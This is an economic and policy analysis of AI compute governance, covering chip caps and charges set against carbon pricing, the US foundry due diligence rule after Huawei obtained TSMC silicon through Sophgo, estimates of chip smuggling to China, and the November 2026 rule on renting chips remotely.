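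Now the government caps production at 80,000 chips. The buyers bid against each other until the price passes $35,000 and the universities drop out. Total computing falls by 20 percent, but the lab still gets its 80,000 chips, at a higher price. A charge of $5,000 per chip, passed on in full, would have the same effect by raising the price to $39,000.

If the government instead bans the lab from buying, the universities keep their chips. But the lab would still pay up to $60,000 for a chip, so anyone who bought one for $34,000 and secretly resold it to the lab could make up to $26,000.

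For carbon, the first outcome would be a success, because every ton does the same damage and the buyers who value fuel least would give it up first. Chips are different because the market might cut the universities' harmless weather forecasting while the lab continues to train the model that worries the government.

The example depends on what each buyer would pay for its last few chips. If the lab valued its last 20,000 at only $30,000 each, it would give those up before the universities gave up theirs. But recent behavior suggests the top labs will pay a great deal. Hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of its larger neighbor, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

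A 30 percent price increase is also easier for a large lab to absorb than for a university team. The 90-day training run on 100,000 chips uses 216 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, which is within the range Denain and Wu assume, it costs $432 million, and the increase adds about $130 million. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and the extra cost is about 0.3 percent of that. A university team with a $1 million grant could rent 500,000 chip-hours before the increase and only about 385,000 after it.

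Shortages have already raised prices for people with no part in frontier AI. AI chips compete with phones, cars and game consoles for memory, and demand for AI chips drove up prices in all those industries in 2025. If demand for AI continues to outgrow supply, Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models while those willing to pay keep access to the best ones. The smaller models are improving quickly, so everyday users may not lose much capability in absolute terms.

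### The chip count as an upper limit

Defenders of compute controls can reply that a chip count is useful even if it doesn't predict harm, because it sets an upper limit on how much anyone can compute. If each chip performs at most 10^15 operations per second, 100,000 chips cannot perform more than about 3.2 × 10^27 operations in a year, whatever their owner intends.

This limit is very strong for small clusters. The proposed treaty on artificial superintelligence would leave sets of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips working perfectly could perform about 5 × 10^23 operations a year, so they would need roughly 200 years to reach 10^26. An inspector who was sure a site had only 16 chips could rule out a training run of that size without knowing what the chips were doing.

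The limit on the world's total is much weaker. At full utilization, about 40,000 chips, or 0.2 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, could complete the 3 × 10^26 run in 90 days. Governments would have to remove 99.8 percent of the world's AI compute to prevent such a run with a limit on the total alone. A limit on the total can slow the industry, but ruling out a particular run requires a limit on each cluster, which fails if someone links several clusters together.

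Owners under a cap would also try to get more from the chips they had. Raising utilization from 20 to 40 percent would double the chips' output. Utilization can't go past 100 percent, but there is no known limit to how much algorithms can improve. If algorithms became 10 times as efficient each year, then after three years the 16 chips could in a year train a model that takes 5 × 10^26 operations today, about as many as Grok 4 took.

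*The Closing Window* accepts this, and its plan for restraining AI would restrict research that makes training more efficient. A carbon cap needs no such restriction, because better engines make the cap easier to meet. Limits on AI research would be far more intrusive than factory inspections, because governments would have to track what researchers were working on. The paper suggests interviewing researchers regularly.

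### How far each aim survives

A charge on chips is a poor way to price harm, because identical chips can do anything from forecasting storms to helping a criminal. It works better for costs common to all computing, such as electricity. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, whatever the task. But data centers already have electricity meters, and a charge on metered power would be more accurate.

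The chip count is best suited to limiting the world's total compute, provided it includes chips already installed and weights each one by its speed. The limit would do little to determine who gets the chips, and it would have to shrink as algorithms improved. To keep the most capable possible model from improving, governments would have to cut the compute available for training by about 63 percent a year if algorithms improved 2.7-fold a year, and by 90 percent if they improved 10-fold. A government that wanted only to slow AI development could tighten the limit more gradually.

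Regulators who want to stop or license particular training runs cannot tell from a chip count which runs are dangerous, but they can use it to shorten the list of places to look. Epoch AI makes a similar case for measuring training compute, which regulators could use to choose which models to study more closely. At the end of 2025, the world had enough chips for at most 200 clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents. A regulator with complete records would therefore have had at most 200 places to check for a run that needed a cluster that large. If better algorithms cut the requirement to 1,000 chips, the same stock could form 20,000 clusters of the required size.

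## Writing a duty for chip factories and packagers

A fab that must report its AI chips first has to identify them. The same factories make chips for phones, cars and data centers, usually from another company's design. Since January 2025, the United States has had a rule for this problem, which the industry calls the foundry due diligence rule (a foundry is a fab that makes chips for outside designers). It requires fabs and packagers to establish what they are making, and for whom, before they export it, but it does not tax chips or limit their number.

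The rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that handles export controls. BIS claims authority over fabs in Taiwan and South Korea because advanced chipmaking depends on American technology, software and tools.

### Huawei's chips at TSMC

The United States has barred the Chinese company Huawei from buying such chips since 2020. In October 2024, the analysis firm TechInsights found that TSMC had made a key piece of silicon in two of Huawei's AI processors, the Ascend 910B and 910C.

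According to a letter to BIS from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), a Chinese chip designer called Sophgo, which the committee calls Huawei's front company, ordered the silicon as if for its own products and diverted it to Huawei. TSMC made roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, and Huawei obtained millions of pieces of silicon this way in 2023 and 2024. The committee took these figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, so they are outside estimates, not TSMC's.

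TSMC now faces a possible $1 billion penalty, about twice the value of the wafers, and has stopped working with other firms over similar concerns. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) announced the US government's response, the new rule, on January 15, 2025. That day BIS also added Sophgo and 15 other organizations to its Entity List, which names organizations that need special licenses to receive American technology.

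TSMC's checks on its customer had not stopped the orders. The evidence came from Huawei's finished processors, much as red dye in a truck's tank revealed diesel tax evasion. Even with a duty on fabs, therefore, somebody still has to examine products at the other end of the supply chain.

### Presuming that an advanced chip is an AI chip

US export controls define an AI chip mainly by a score called total processing performance:

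**score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number processed**

With 8-bit numbers, Nvidia's H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed and gets the same score, so a designer gains nothing by quoting its speed at a different precision.

A data center chip is in the most tightly controlled category if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92, where density is the score per square millimeter of advanced silicon. A chip that scores 2,400 on 400 square millimeters has a density of 6, so it is in this category. The same score on 500 square millimeters gives a density of 4.8, which puts the chip in a less restricted category.

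A fab may not know a chip's score, but it knows which process it used to make the chip. The rule, BIS (2025), therefore covers every logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometer or newer process, as well as any logic chip whose transistors are not flat. A fab or packager that wants to export one of these must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip meant for data centers. Unless the exporter can overcome that presumption, it must follow the licensing rules for AI chips, which in January 2025 required a license for exports to every country.

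The presumption is wrong for most of the chips it covers, since AI chips are a small share of advanced silicon and the rule also covers older processes. But wrongly treating a phone chip as an AI chip creates only paperwork and perhaps a delay, which is far less serious than wrongly believing a customer, which can send AI chips to Huawei.

Before 2025, BIS asked fabs to look for warning signs. From October 2023, fabs were supposed to investigate orders for products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits, and fabs had no guidance for those chips. The 2025 rule reversed the burden, so a fab now needs a reason to believe that a chip is harmless.

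### Three ways to overcome the presumption

Fabs and packagers can overcome the presumption with a statement, called an attestation, from someone BIS is willing to trust.

| Route | Who attests | What the attestation must show |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted designer | A designer that BIS has approved or that qualifies as "authorized" | The chip's performance is below the limits |
| Packaging by the fab | The fab, using a site outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, which include China | The packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors |
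| Approved packager | A packager on BIS's list | The packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors |

BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Google's parent company. The list also includes Boeing and Honeywell, which shows that the presumption affects a wide range of industries. Officials from several agencies considered each company's export record, where it is headquartered and its ability to prevent diversion. BIS initially approved 24 packagers, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Amkor.

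Authorized designers qualify without this vetting if they are headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no parent company in China or another embargoed country, and agree to give the fab information for BIS. The status was meant to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, a designer would have kept it only by applying for full approval, and then only for 180 days. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and the agency more time to process applications.

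The other two routes require a transistor count. The rule lets a fab estimate the count by multiplying the area of each piece of silicon by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimeter. If a process fits 100 million and the piece measures 250 square millimeters, the estimate is 25 billion, which is under the limit. A package with two such pieces has an estimated 50 billion, which is over the limit.

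This method tends to overestimate because real designs rarely fill all the available space. A 350-square-millimeter piece made with the same process would be estimated at 35 billion transistors even if it had only 28 billion. In close cases like this, the fab or packager can get a better estimate by running standard design software on the chip's layout file.

The limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 onward. The 2025 text gives no figure for 2028.

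None of these routes helps with a real AI chip. Nvidia will truthfully say that its chip exceeds the performance limits, so the presumption stands and TSMC needs a license or an exemption. BIS exempted shipments between private companies that develop or produce the chips, but only if the chips come from approved or authorized designers, whereas most ordinary chips need only a trusted statement.

### Why BIS chose the process and the transistor count

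A license based directly on performance would be more precise, because BIS wants to control performance. But a fab often cannot check how a chip will perform. According to BIS, contracts may forbid the fab to analyze a customer's design file, and even with the file it can be hard to work out how fast the chip will be. A fab that relies on the customer's own figures has little protection against a customer who lies. The chip's eventual use is even harder to check, because it depends on buyers the fab may never meet.

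The fab can verify the manufacturing process by itself, but it can verify the transistor count only by talking to the packager. This is because the packager can join several pieces of silicon, each harmless alone, into a chip more powerful than any of the pieces the fab made.

Using these measures sacrifices accuracy. A transistor count doesn't measure how many operations a chip performs, and BIS says only that a chip below the limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. Transistor count is a stand-in for performance, which is itself a poor stand-in for harm. The limit also has to keep up with the technology, and BIS has already had to lower it from 50 billion to 30 billion transistors within 15 months.

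A refinery has a much easier job than a fab. It can measure the carbon in a gallon of gasoline, and nothing done to the gasoline afterward will add more. It also doesn't need to know who the buyer is, because the tax is the same for everyone. A fab's measurement is provisional until the packager has finished, and a chip that is legal to sell to one company may be illegal to sell to another. German fuel distributors have to collect paperwork on a buyer only when the fuel is going to a factory that already pays for its emissions, whereas for a fab that exports advanced chips, the identity of the designer or packager matters for almost every order.

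### What the fabs report

Fabs that make controlled or presumed AI chips for authorized designers must report to BIS every quarter. Each report lists the designer's name, address and contact person, the products and model numbers, and the quantity sold. The report is due about a month after the quarter ends.

The fab must also complete a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer. Some concern the company's legitimacy, such as whether it lacks a website or has an invalid address. Others concern the order, such as whether the quantity is too large for a company of that size or the buyer is paying more than the market price. Any "yes" is a warning sign that the fab has to resolve before going ahead.

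BIS put this duty on fabs for much the same reason that economists favor pricing carbon at refineries. Few companies can make these chips, and those companies can help check the far larger number of designers and packagers they work with. The agency expected the rule to generate 375 extra license applications a year, at 29.4 minutes each, and 1,704 other submissions taking 385 hours in total. For the whole industry, that is less than 570 hours a year, or under a third of one full-time job. The estimate looks plausible only if it covers filling in forms and leaves out investigating customers.

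The reports leave out chips made for approved designers, so they don't cover Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon. This makes sense if the purpose is to catch another Sophgo, because the companies that BIS knows least about pose the greatest risk. But it means that the government cannot use the reports to count the AI chips that exist. A government that wanted to cap the world's compute, or to know how many large clusters that compute could support, would need reports on the approved designers most of all. The fabs already have the sales records, so extending the duty to cover these designers' chips would probably take little extra work.

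### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the US industry by revenue, sent BIS its objections in March 2025. It accepted the need for export controls but thought the rule was too broad and some of its requirements were impossible to meet.

One request was to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which are far below the limit and unlikely to be useful for training AI. But a packager could join four pieces of 9 billion transistors each into a chip of 36 billion. The association partly anticipated this and said that if BIS was worried, the exemption could exclude chips with high-bandwidth memory or an equivalent, such as direct connections between pieces of silicon.

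The association also wanted an exemption for prototypes. Several designers often share a single wafer to save money, and each gets a few hundred pieces to test. As a fallback, the association proposed a ceiling of 600 pieces, or 10 wafers, per customer for each production run. Millions of pieces reached Huawei, and it would take more than 3,000 batches of 600 to supply 2 million. The exemption would carry little risk as long as BIS limited how many batches related companies could order in total, although 10 full wafers could hold considerably more than 600 pieces. The case for exempting the test chips a fab makes to check its own processes is at least as good, since those chips come back to the fab after packaging.

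The most serious complaint was about timing. If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the fab needs the packager's attestation about the final chip before it ships the silicon. But the packager cannot examine a chip it hasn't yet assembled. It can only describe the planned design, using technical details it must get from the fab. The association asked BIS to drop the requirement for shipments to approved packagers. BIS could instead ask the packager to describe the planned design before shipment and confirm the transistor count afterward.

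Chips also contain dummy transistors, which do no computing and serve only to keep the surface even during manufacturing. The association wanted them left out of the count. Under the rule, companies that use design software must count "both active and passive" transistors, but the rule doesn't specify whether dummies are passive. For a chip near the limit, including dummies in the count could determine whether it needs a license.

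The association's request about subsidiaries is harder to accept. It asked BIS to treat every subsidiary of an approved packager as approved, or at least to let the parent company vouch for packaging sites in embargoed countries. But BIS had deliberately refused to accept a fab's own packaging in those countries, and a parent's signature would not give American inspectors better access to those sites.

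BIS amended the relevant part of the rule in April 2026 but changed only the dates and took up none of these requests. Its next revision made the rule stricter.

### What changed in November 2026

The foundry rule was legally vulnerable because its worldwide license requirement came from a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued the same week. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that regulation, and companies began to wonder which connected requirements still applied. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), BIS even received questions about a 2023 license requirement that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved to another section of the regulations. The agency replied that chips going to companies headquartered in China still needed a license.

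In August 2026, the House Select Committee on China asked for a similar clarification for fabs. As far as the committee knew, TSMC and others were still following the foundry rule, but a fab could have argued that it no longer had to.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide license requirement. BIS kept the presumption for fabs and packagers but made it harder to overcome. The rule also requires licenses for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. It restricts data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

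The routes open to a fab now depend on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). If either place is in one of the five countries, or in a country that earlier controls covered, such as China or Russia, a transistor count from the fab or an approved packager no longer overcomes the presumption, and the designer itself must be approved or authorized (이, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 2026).

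BIS says the change gives the US government oversight of companies in these places that use advanced fabs in other countries. One more specific description of the target is Chinese-backed companies that set up in Southeast Asia and order AI chips from fabs in South Korea and Taiwan while appearing to stay under the transistor limit.

The change makes the rule depend less on what the chip is and more on who designed it. Suppose a start-up in Malaysia designs a hearing-aid chip with 2 billion transistors. Before November, a fab could export it once an approved packager had confirmed the transistor count. Now the fab needs a license unless BIS recognizes the start-up as an approved or authorized designer, even though the chip is clearly not an AI chip like the H100. The 2025 criteria bar designers headquartered in China from both statuses, so a license application appears to be their only option,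 however small the chip.

Smaller designers were the main users of the routes that BIS has closed, according to 이, and six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean companies that may lose business as a result. No one knows how many harmless orders the change will delay. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still add an exemption for very small chips.

### What an upstream duty must specify

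A law that places a duty on fabs or packagers has to define the unit it counts. A license needs only a threshold. A tax or a cap needs a quantity, and the performance score is better than the number of chips because a flat charge per chip would push buyers toward the most powerful models. A charge of $1,000 on an H100 works out to about 6 cents per point, and at that rate the charge on a chip with twice the score would be $2,000. Carbon taxes likewise charge for tons of carbon rather than barrels or truckloads.

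The law must also name the responsible party. For a tax, the packager is the natural choice, because the AI chip first exists as a product when it leaves the packaging plant. For a rule against diversion, both the fab and the packager need duties, since neither knows enough alone. The hardest question is who should be liable when a designer lies. A fab that is always liable will refuse small customers it cannot check, as TSMC has apparently begun to do, but one that is never liable has little reason to look beyond the paperwork.

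The foundry rule relies mostly on attestations as evidence. An inspector could check them by comparing the fab's records with the packager's. Say a fab ships 1,000 wafers with 60 usable pieces of silicon on each, or 60,000 in all. The packager reports 27,000 finished chips with two pieces in each, and 1,000 pieces scrapped. That accounts for 55,000 pieces, and the inspector can ask both companies about the other 5,000. Another option is to test the chips. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires independent testing in the United States to verify the performance of certain chips before companies can export them to China. Testing every shipment would be slow, but random tests of finished chips could catch a false transistor count or performance figure. Tests would not reveal a falsely named customer, so it also helps to open up products on the market, as TechInsights did.

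The reporting interval depends on the purpose. Quarterly reports are frequent enough for a tax or a count of the world's chips, but slow for stopping diversion. Silicon that a fab exports on the first day of a quarter may not appear in a report for four months, and by then a packager could have built it into finished chips and sent them to the wrong buyer. Requiring a report before a new customer's first large order would deal with this better than making every fab report monthly.

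Finally, the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule, even though some violations will go undetected. If a fab made $250 million in profit on $500 million of forbidden orders, a $1 billion fine would outweigh the profit on average only if the government caught more than one such case in four. Front companies are harder to deter because they may have few assets to lose and their owners can start new ones. Most of the penalty therefore has to fall on companies that expect to stay in business, which at this end of the supply chain are the fabs and packagers.

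## Checking what escapes through foreign chips, smuggling and rental

A duty on fabs and packagers works only as far as a government can track the chips. A company that the rule blocks from buying AI chips can still buy them from a maker the rule doesn't cover, buy smuggled ones, or rent chips in another country. These are all forms of leakage, and research on carbon leakage helps explain which kinds of rules make it more likely.

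### How a charge at home changes prices abroad

Mansur's leakage term depends on how much unregulated suppliers increase their output when a charge raises the price. That depends on their supply elasticity, the percentage by which they increase output when the price rises by 1 percent.

Suppose drivers buy 100 million gallons of gasoline, half of it from regulated refineries and half from foreign ones. A charge raises the price by 10 percent, and drivers cut back to 96 million gallons.

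| Foreign supply elasticity | Foreign sales (million gallons) | Regulated sales (million gallons) | Share of the regulated cut that leaks abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 46 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 51 | 45 | 20% |
| 2 | 60 | 36 | 71% |

Mansur would therefore place the charge at the stage where unregulated suppliers can expand least. He also warns that finely tuned rules may leak more, because a narrowly defined product has more close substitutes.

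Whether prices abroad rise or fall depends on who owes the tax. *Climate Change Policy in the International Context* (Weisbach and Kortum, 2023) works this out for a country that trades fuel with countries that don't tax it. Suppose the world price of oil is $60 a barrel and a large country adds a $10 tax. If its drivers and factories owe the tax, they buy less oil, and the world price might fall to $57. Foreign users, who pay no tax, then burn more. If its oil producers owe the tax, they pump less, and the world price might rise to $63. Foreign users then burn less, but foreign producers pump more.

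Taxes on extraction and on use leak in opposite directions, so Weisbach and Kortum propose combining them. A country that wanted a carbon price of $100 a ton could put $40 on extraction and $60 on emissions from use, and the two effects on the world fuel price would partly cancel. The government would charge domestic producers the full $100, charge $60 on imported fuel and refund $60 on exported fuel. Fuel both produced and burned in the country would then be taxed at $100, exported fuel at $40 and imported fuel at $60. The best split depends on how strongly foreign producers and foreign users respond to prices.

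### Which pattern chips follow

A charge on every chip that TSMC and its rivals ship would work like the tax on oil producers. Chips would cost more everywhere, which would discourage computing in every country and give an advantage to any fab the charge didn't cover.

A charge on computing in American data centers would work like the tax on drivers. American companies would buy fewer chips, so Nvidia would sell more abroad. While chips are scarce, this might happen without a price cut, because foreign customers would immediately buy the spare chips. The effect could be large, since American companies own most of the world's AI compute.

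The United States has mostly used a third policy, a ban on sales to particular countries, which splits the world market in two. Inside China, AI chips become scarcer and more expensive, which encourages Chinese chipmakers just as an extraction tax encourages foreign oil producers. Outside China, chips become slightly easier to buy. Smugglers earn the difference between the two prices, and the same difference lets data centers in third countries charge Chinese customers high rates to rent chips. Weisbach and Kortum's combination of taxes would not close this gap, because it works by steadying a single world price, while a ban is meant to create two.

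### Chips made in China

China makes its own AI chips, but not nearly enough. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated in November that the site had only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient.

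Still, 7 percent of Colossus 2 is about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If Huawei's chips worked together as well as Nvidia's, a cluster that size could match the Grok 4 training run in about five months. Chinese production is therefore a small leak under a rule that limits the world's total compute, but a much more serious one under a rule meant to prevent any single training run as large as Grok 4's.

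Chinese chips are also good enough for some commercial work. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek already uses Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Serving this traffic is inference, which generally needs less communication between chips than training does, so it is weaker evidence that Huawei's chips could replace Nvidia's for a large training run. Some of Huawei's earlier Ascend processors were also not entirely Chinese, because they contained silicon made by TSMC.

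#### Do export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics of the controls argue that they strengthen foreign chipmakers, much as a tax on extraction in one country can help producers elsewhere. Huawei can compete for every order that Nvidia is barred from filling, and it can spend the revenue on better chips. Programmers who would have stayed with Nvidia's software learn to use Huawei's instead. DeepSeek's work on Huawei's Ascend chips is what we would expect if the critics are right.

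Defenders reply that Huawei has enough customers but lacks factories that can make advanced chips in large numbers. Those factories need lithography machines that only ASML builds. ASML is not allowed to sell them to China, so a higher price for Ascend chips doesn't help Huawei buy one. China was also subsidizing its chip industry long before the October 2022 controls, so some of the growth since then would have happened anyway.

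These positions conflict less than they seem to, because supply elasticity depends on how long suppliers have to respond. Within a year or two, Chinese fabs can't add much capacity at any price. Over ten years, high prices could pay for new fabs and for domestic companies that build chipmaking machines. It is hard to measure how much the controls have contributed to the growth of China's chip industry, because nobody can observe how the industry would have grown without them.

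Under Mansur's rule, controls would be most useful on the equipment that fabs need, because suppliers outside the controls can expand least there. A ban on chip sales alone would increase demand for Chinese chips without restricting their supply. This reasoning supports the advice in *The Closing Window* to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. It also implies that controls on finished chips will leak more as China learns to build that equipment itself.

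### Smuggled chips

The most detailed recent estimate of smuggling comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) concludes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If all of them were H100s, that would be roughly 1.25 million chips, with about 12 times the capacity of the Horinger site and about 6 percent of the AI compute that companies worldwide had bought by the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the true capacity could be higher.

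The estimate is based partly on subtracting the AI chips that SemiAnalysis can find in data centers outside China from the number it finds leaving the countries that make them. SemiAnalysis says the second number has consistently been larger. Outsiders can't check its private data, but Nanos and colleagues also use public trade statistics, in which China reports receiving servers from Taiwan worth 75 times as much as Taiwan reports sending.

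Most of that gap need not involve any crime. Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records the country where the goods were made, so a server that passes through Malaysia appears in only one set of figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that anybody may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues point instead to the average value of servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia, $350,000 to $450,000, which they consider far too high for anything but AI hardware. They estimate this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

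An average price is good evidence that AI servers are included, but it can't show how many there were or whether their chips were restricted models. The United States also permits some AI chip exports to China, subject to testing. The two estimates don't independently confirm each other. At Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt, which includes the buildings, 1.5 gigawatts of data centers would cost about $57 billion, and the $11 billion could account for only part of that. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, and these figures may miss most of those chips.

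Official testimony supports the claim that smuggling happens but doesn't establish how much. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators on December 3 that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

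Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny that runs data centers from Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell smuggling from rental. It reportedly made $12 billion worth of deals for Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some of the chips may have gone to China, and *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to chips. Both remain suspicions, but a seller who looked only at the original order would have had trouble telling whether the buyer planned to use the chips in Singapore, send them to China, or keep them in place and rent them to a Chinese customer.

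Smuggling does more lasting damage to a chip rule than to a fuel tax because chips last for years. Even if the government stopped all smuggling tomorrow, the chips already in China could still be training models in 2030.

### Using a chip without importing it

Renting lets developers use chips in another country without importing them. A developer in Shanghai can send its program and data over the internet to a data center in Malaysia, run the computation there and download the results. Gasoline can't be used remotely like this, because it has to be in the car that burns it.

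Until November 2026, American export rules generally allowed companies in China to rent advanced chips located abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the policy to an opinion that BIS issued in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. The opinion concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules. A seller therefore needed a license to ship an H100 to a company in China, but a data center in Malaysia could rent the same chip to that company without one.

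In Mansur's terms, rental is the most elastic source of supply. A new Chinese fab takes years to build, and a smuggler has to get each chip across a border. A data center that already has the chips can take on a Chinese customer as soon as they agree on a price.

Chinese developers have made real use of overseas chip rental. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was mapping how they legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, a practice that had drawn attention after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to rented chips entirely. Moonshot may have an interest in exaggerating the harm,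 but a delay that long would mean that neither Chinese chips nor smuggled ones can easily replace rented ones.

### What the November 2026 rule requires of data centers

The rule that tightened the duties of fabs and packagers also created an end-use control on data centers, so a license to supply chips now depends on who will use the computing power.

| Part of the rule | What it provides |
|---|---|
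| Who needs a license | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips knowing that a data center will use them to supply significant compute to a covered company |
| Covered companies | Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China |
| Significant compute | More than 12 million points of total processing performance, at one data center or across linked ones |
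| Exempt use | Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies run |
| Existing services | The data center needs a license within 90 days of November 19, 2026, or by February 17, 2027 |
| Applications | BIS decides case by case |

The arms embargo list has more than 20 countries, including Iran and North Korea. An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, which together draw a little under 1 megawatt.

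A data center in Japan with 5,000 H100s can rent 600 of them to a Chinese developer without a license, because they add up to 9.5 million points. If it rents out 1,000, which add up to 15.8 million, the supplier or the data center needs a license. Splitting the 1,000 chips between two buildings doesn't remove the requirement if the buildings are linked, which Morrison Foerster explains as sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data as a unified whole. Two unlinked sites with 500 chips each would both be under the threshold.

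The legal duty begins with the chip supplier but can pass to the data center operator. If an operator buys chips for Japanese customers and later rents too many of them to Chinese customers, BIS treats the change of use as a reason to require a license, even if the operator took no part in the original export. Operators must also investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, since a Chinese developer could rent through a subsidiary in another country.

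Under the rule, an operator that was already serving Chinese customers and doesn't get a license in time will "face future export restrictions." This threat is serious for a company that needs new chips every year, but much less so for one that already has all the chips it wants.

#### The five added countries

The other new license requirement covers chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of how the buyer plans to use them. If the chips never arrive, nobody can smuggle them onward or rent them out. Chips for companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets the reporting conditions. Those conditions require a monthly report, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Some shipments already on their way on November 19 have until December 21 to arrive.

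A list of countries is the kind of finely tuned rule that Mansur warns about, because a data center in an unlisted country is a close substitute for one in Malaysia. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, and BIS says it will consider import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. Deciding which countries tolerate it will be partly political. Weisbach and Kortum expect the same of carbon charges at the border, where a government has to judge whether another country's climate policy is strict enough for an exemption.

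#### What the threshold leaves out

At 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, 760 H100s would perform about 10^25 operations in a year, a fiftieth of what it took to train Grok 4. No developer could train a model on Grok 4's scale in a reasonable time at one data center below the threshold.

A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s at each of 20 unlinked data centers, which would give it 14,000 chips without passing the threshold at any site. Using them all for one training run would probably make the sites "linked," but answering users' questions would not, because each site can handle different users on its own. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the firm's analysis, reports that Chinese developers may start to train models in China and run them overseas. If limits on rental moved training to China, demand for Huawei's chips and smuggled ones would increase.

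Data centers in the United States are a larger gap. The new control applies only to exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't cover chips that an American seller sells to an American data center. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The American government can at least inspect those data centers and order their operators to disconnect a customer, which it can't easily do in Malaysia.

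### The case for and against the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls its rule on remote access a "logical extension" of its existing controls. If a Chinese company may not own an AI chip because of what it could do with it, letting the company rent thousands of them makes little sense. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) makes this argument by saying that protections for remote access should match those for physical shipments. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years.

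Some of the criticism concerns how the government made the rule. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. The government also put the rule into force without first asking for comments, which Johnson notes agencies often do only in emergencies. A practical reason for skipping that step is that a public warning would have given Chinese companies time to sign contracts and stock up on chips. But data center operators then had no chance to point out problems with the threshold before it applied to them.

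Morrison Foerster thinks the rule makes contestable statements about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion have good reason to worry about these statements, because they had official guidance that cloud computing was outside the rules.

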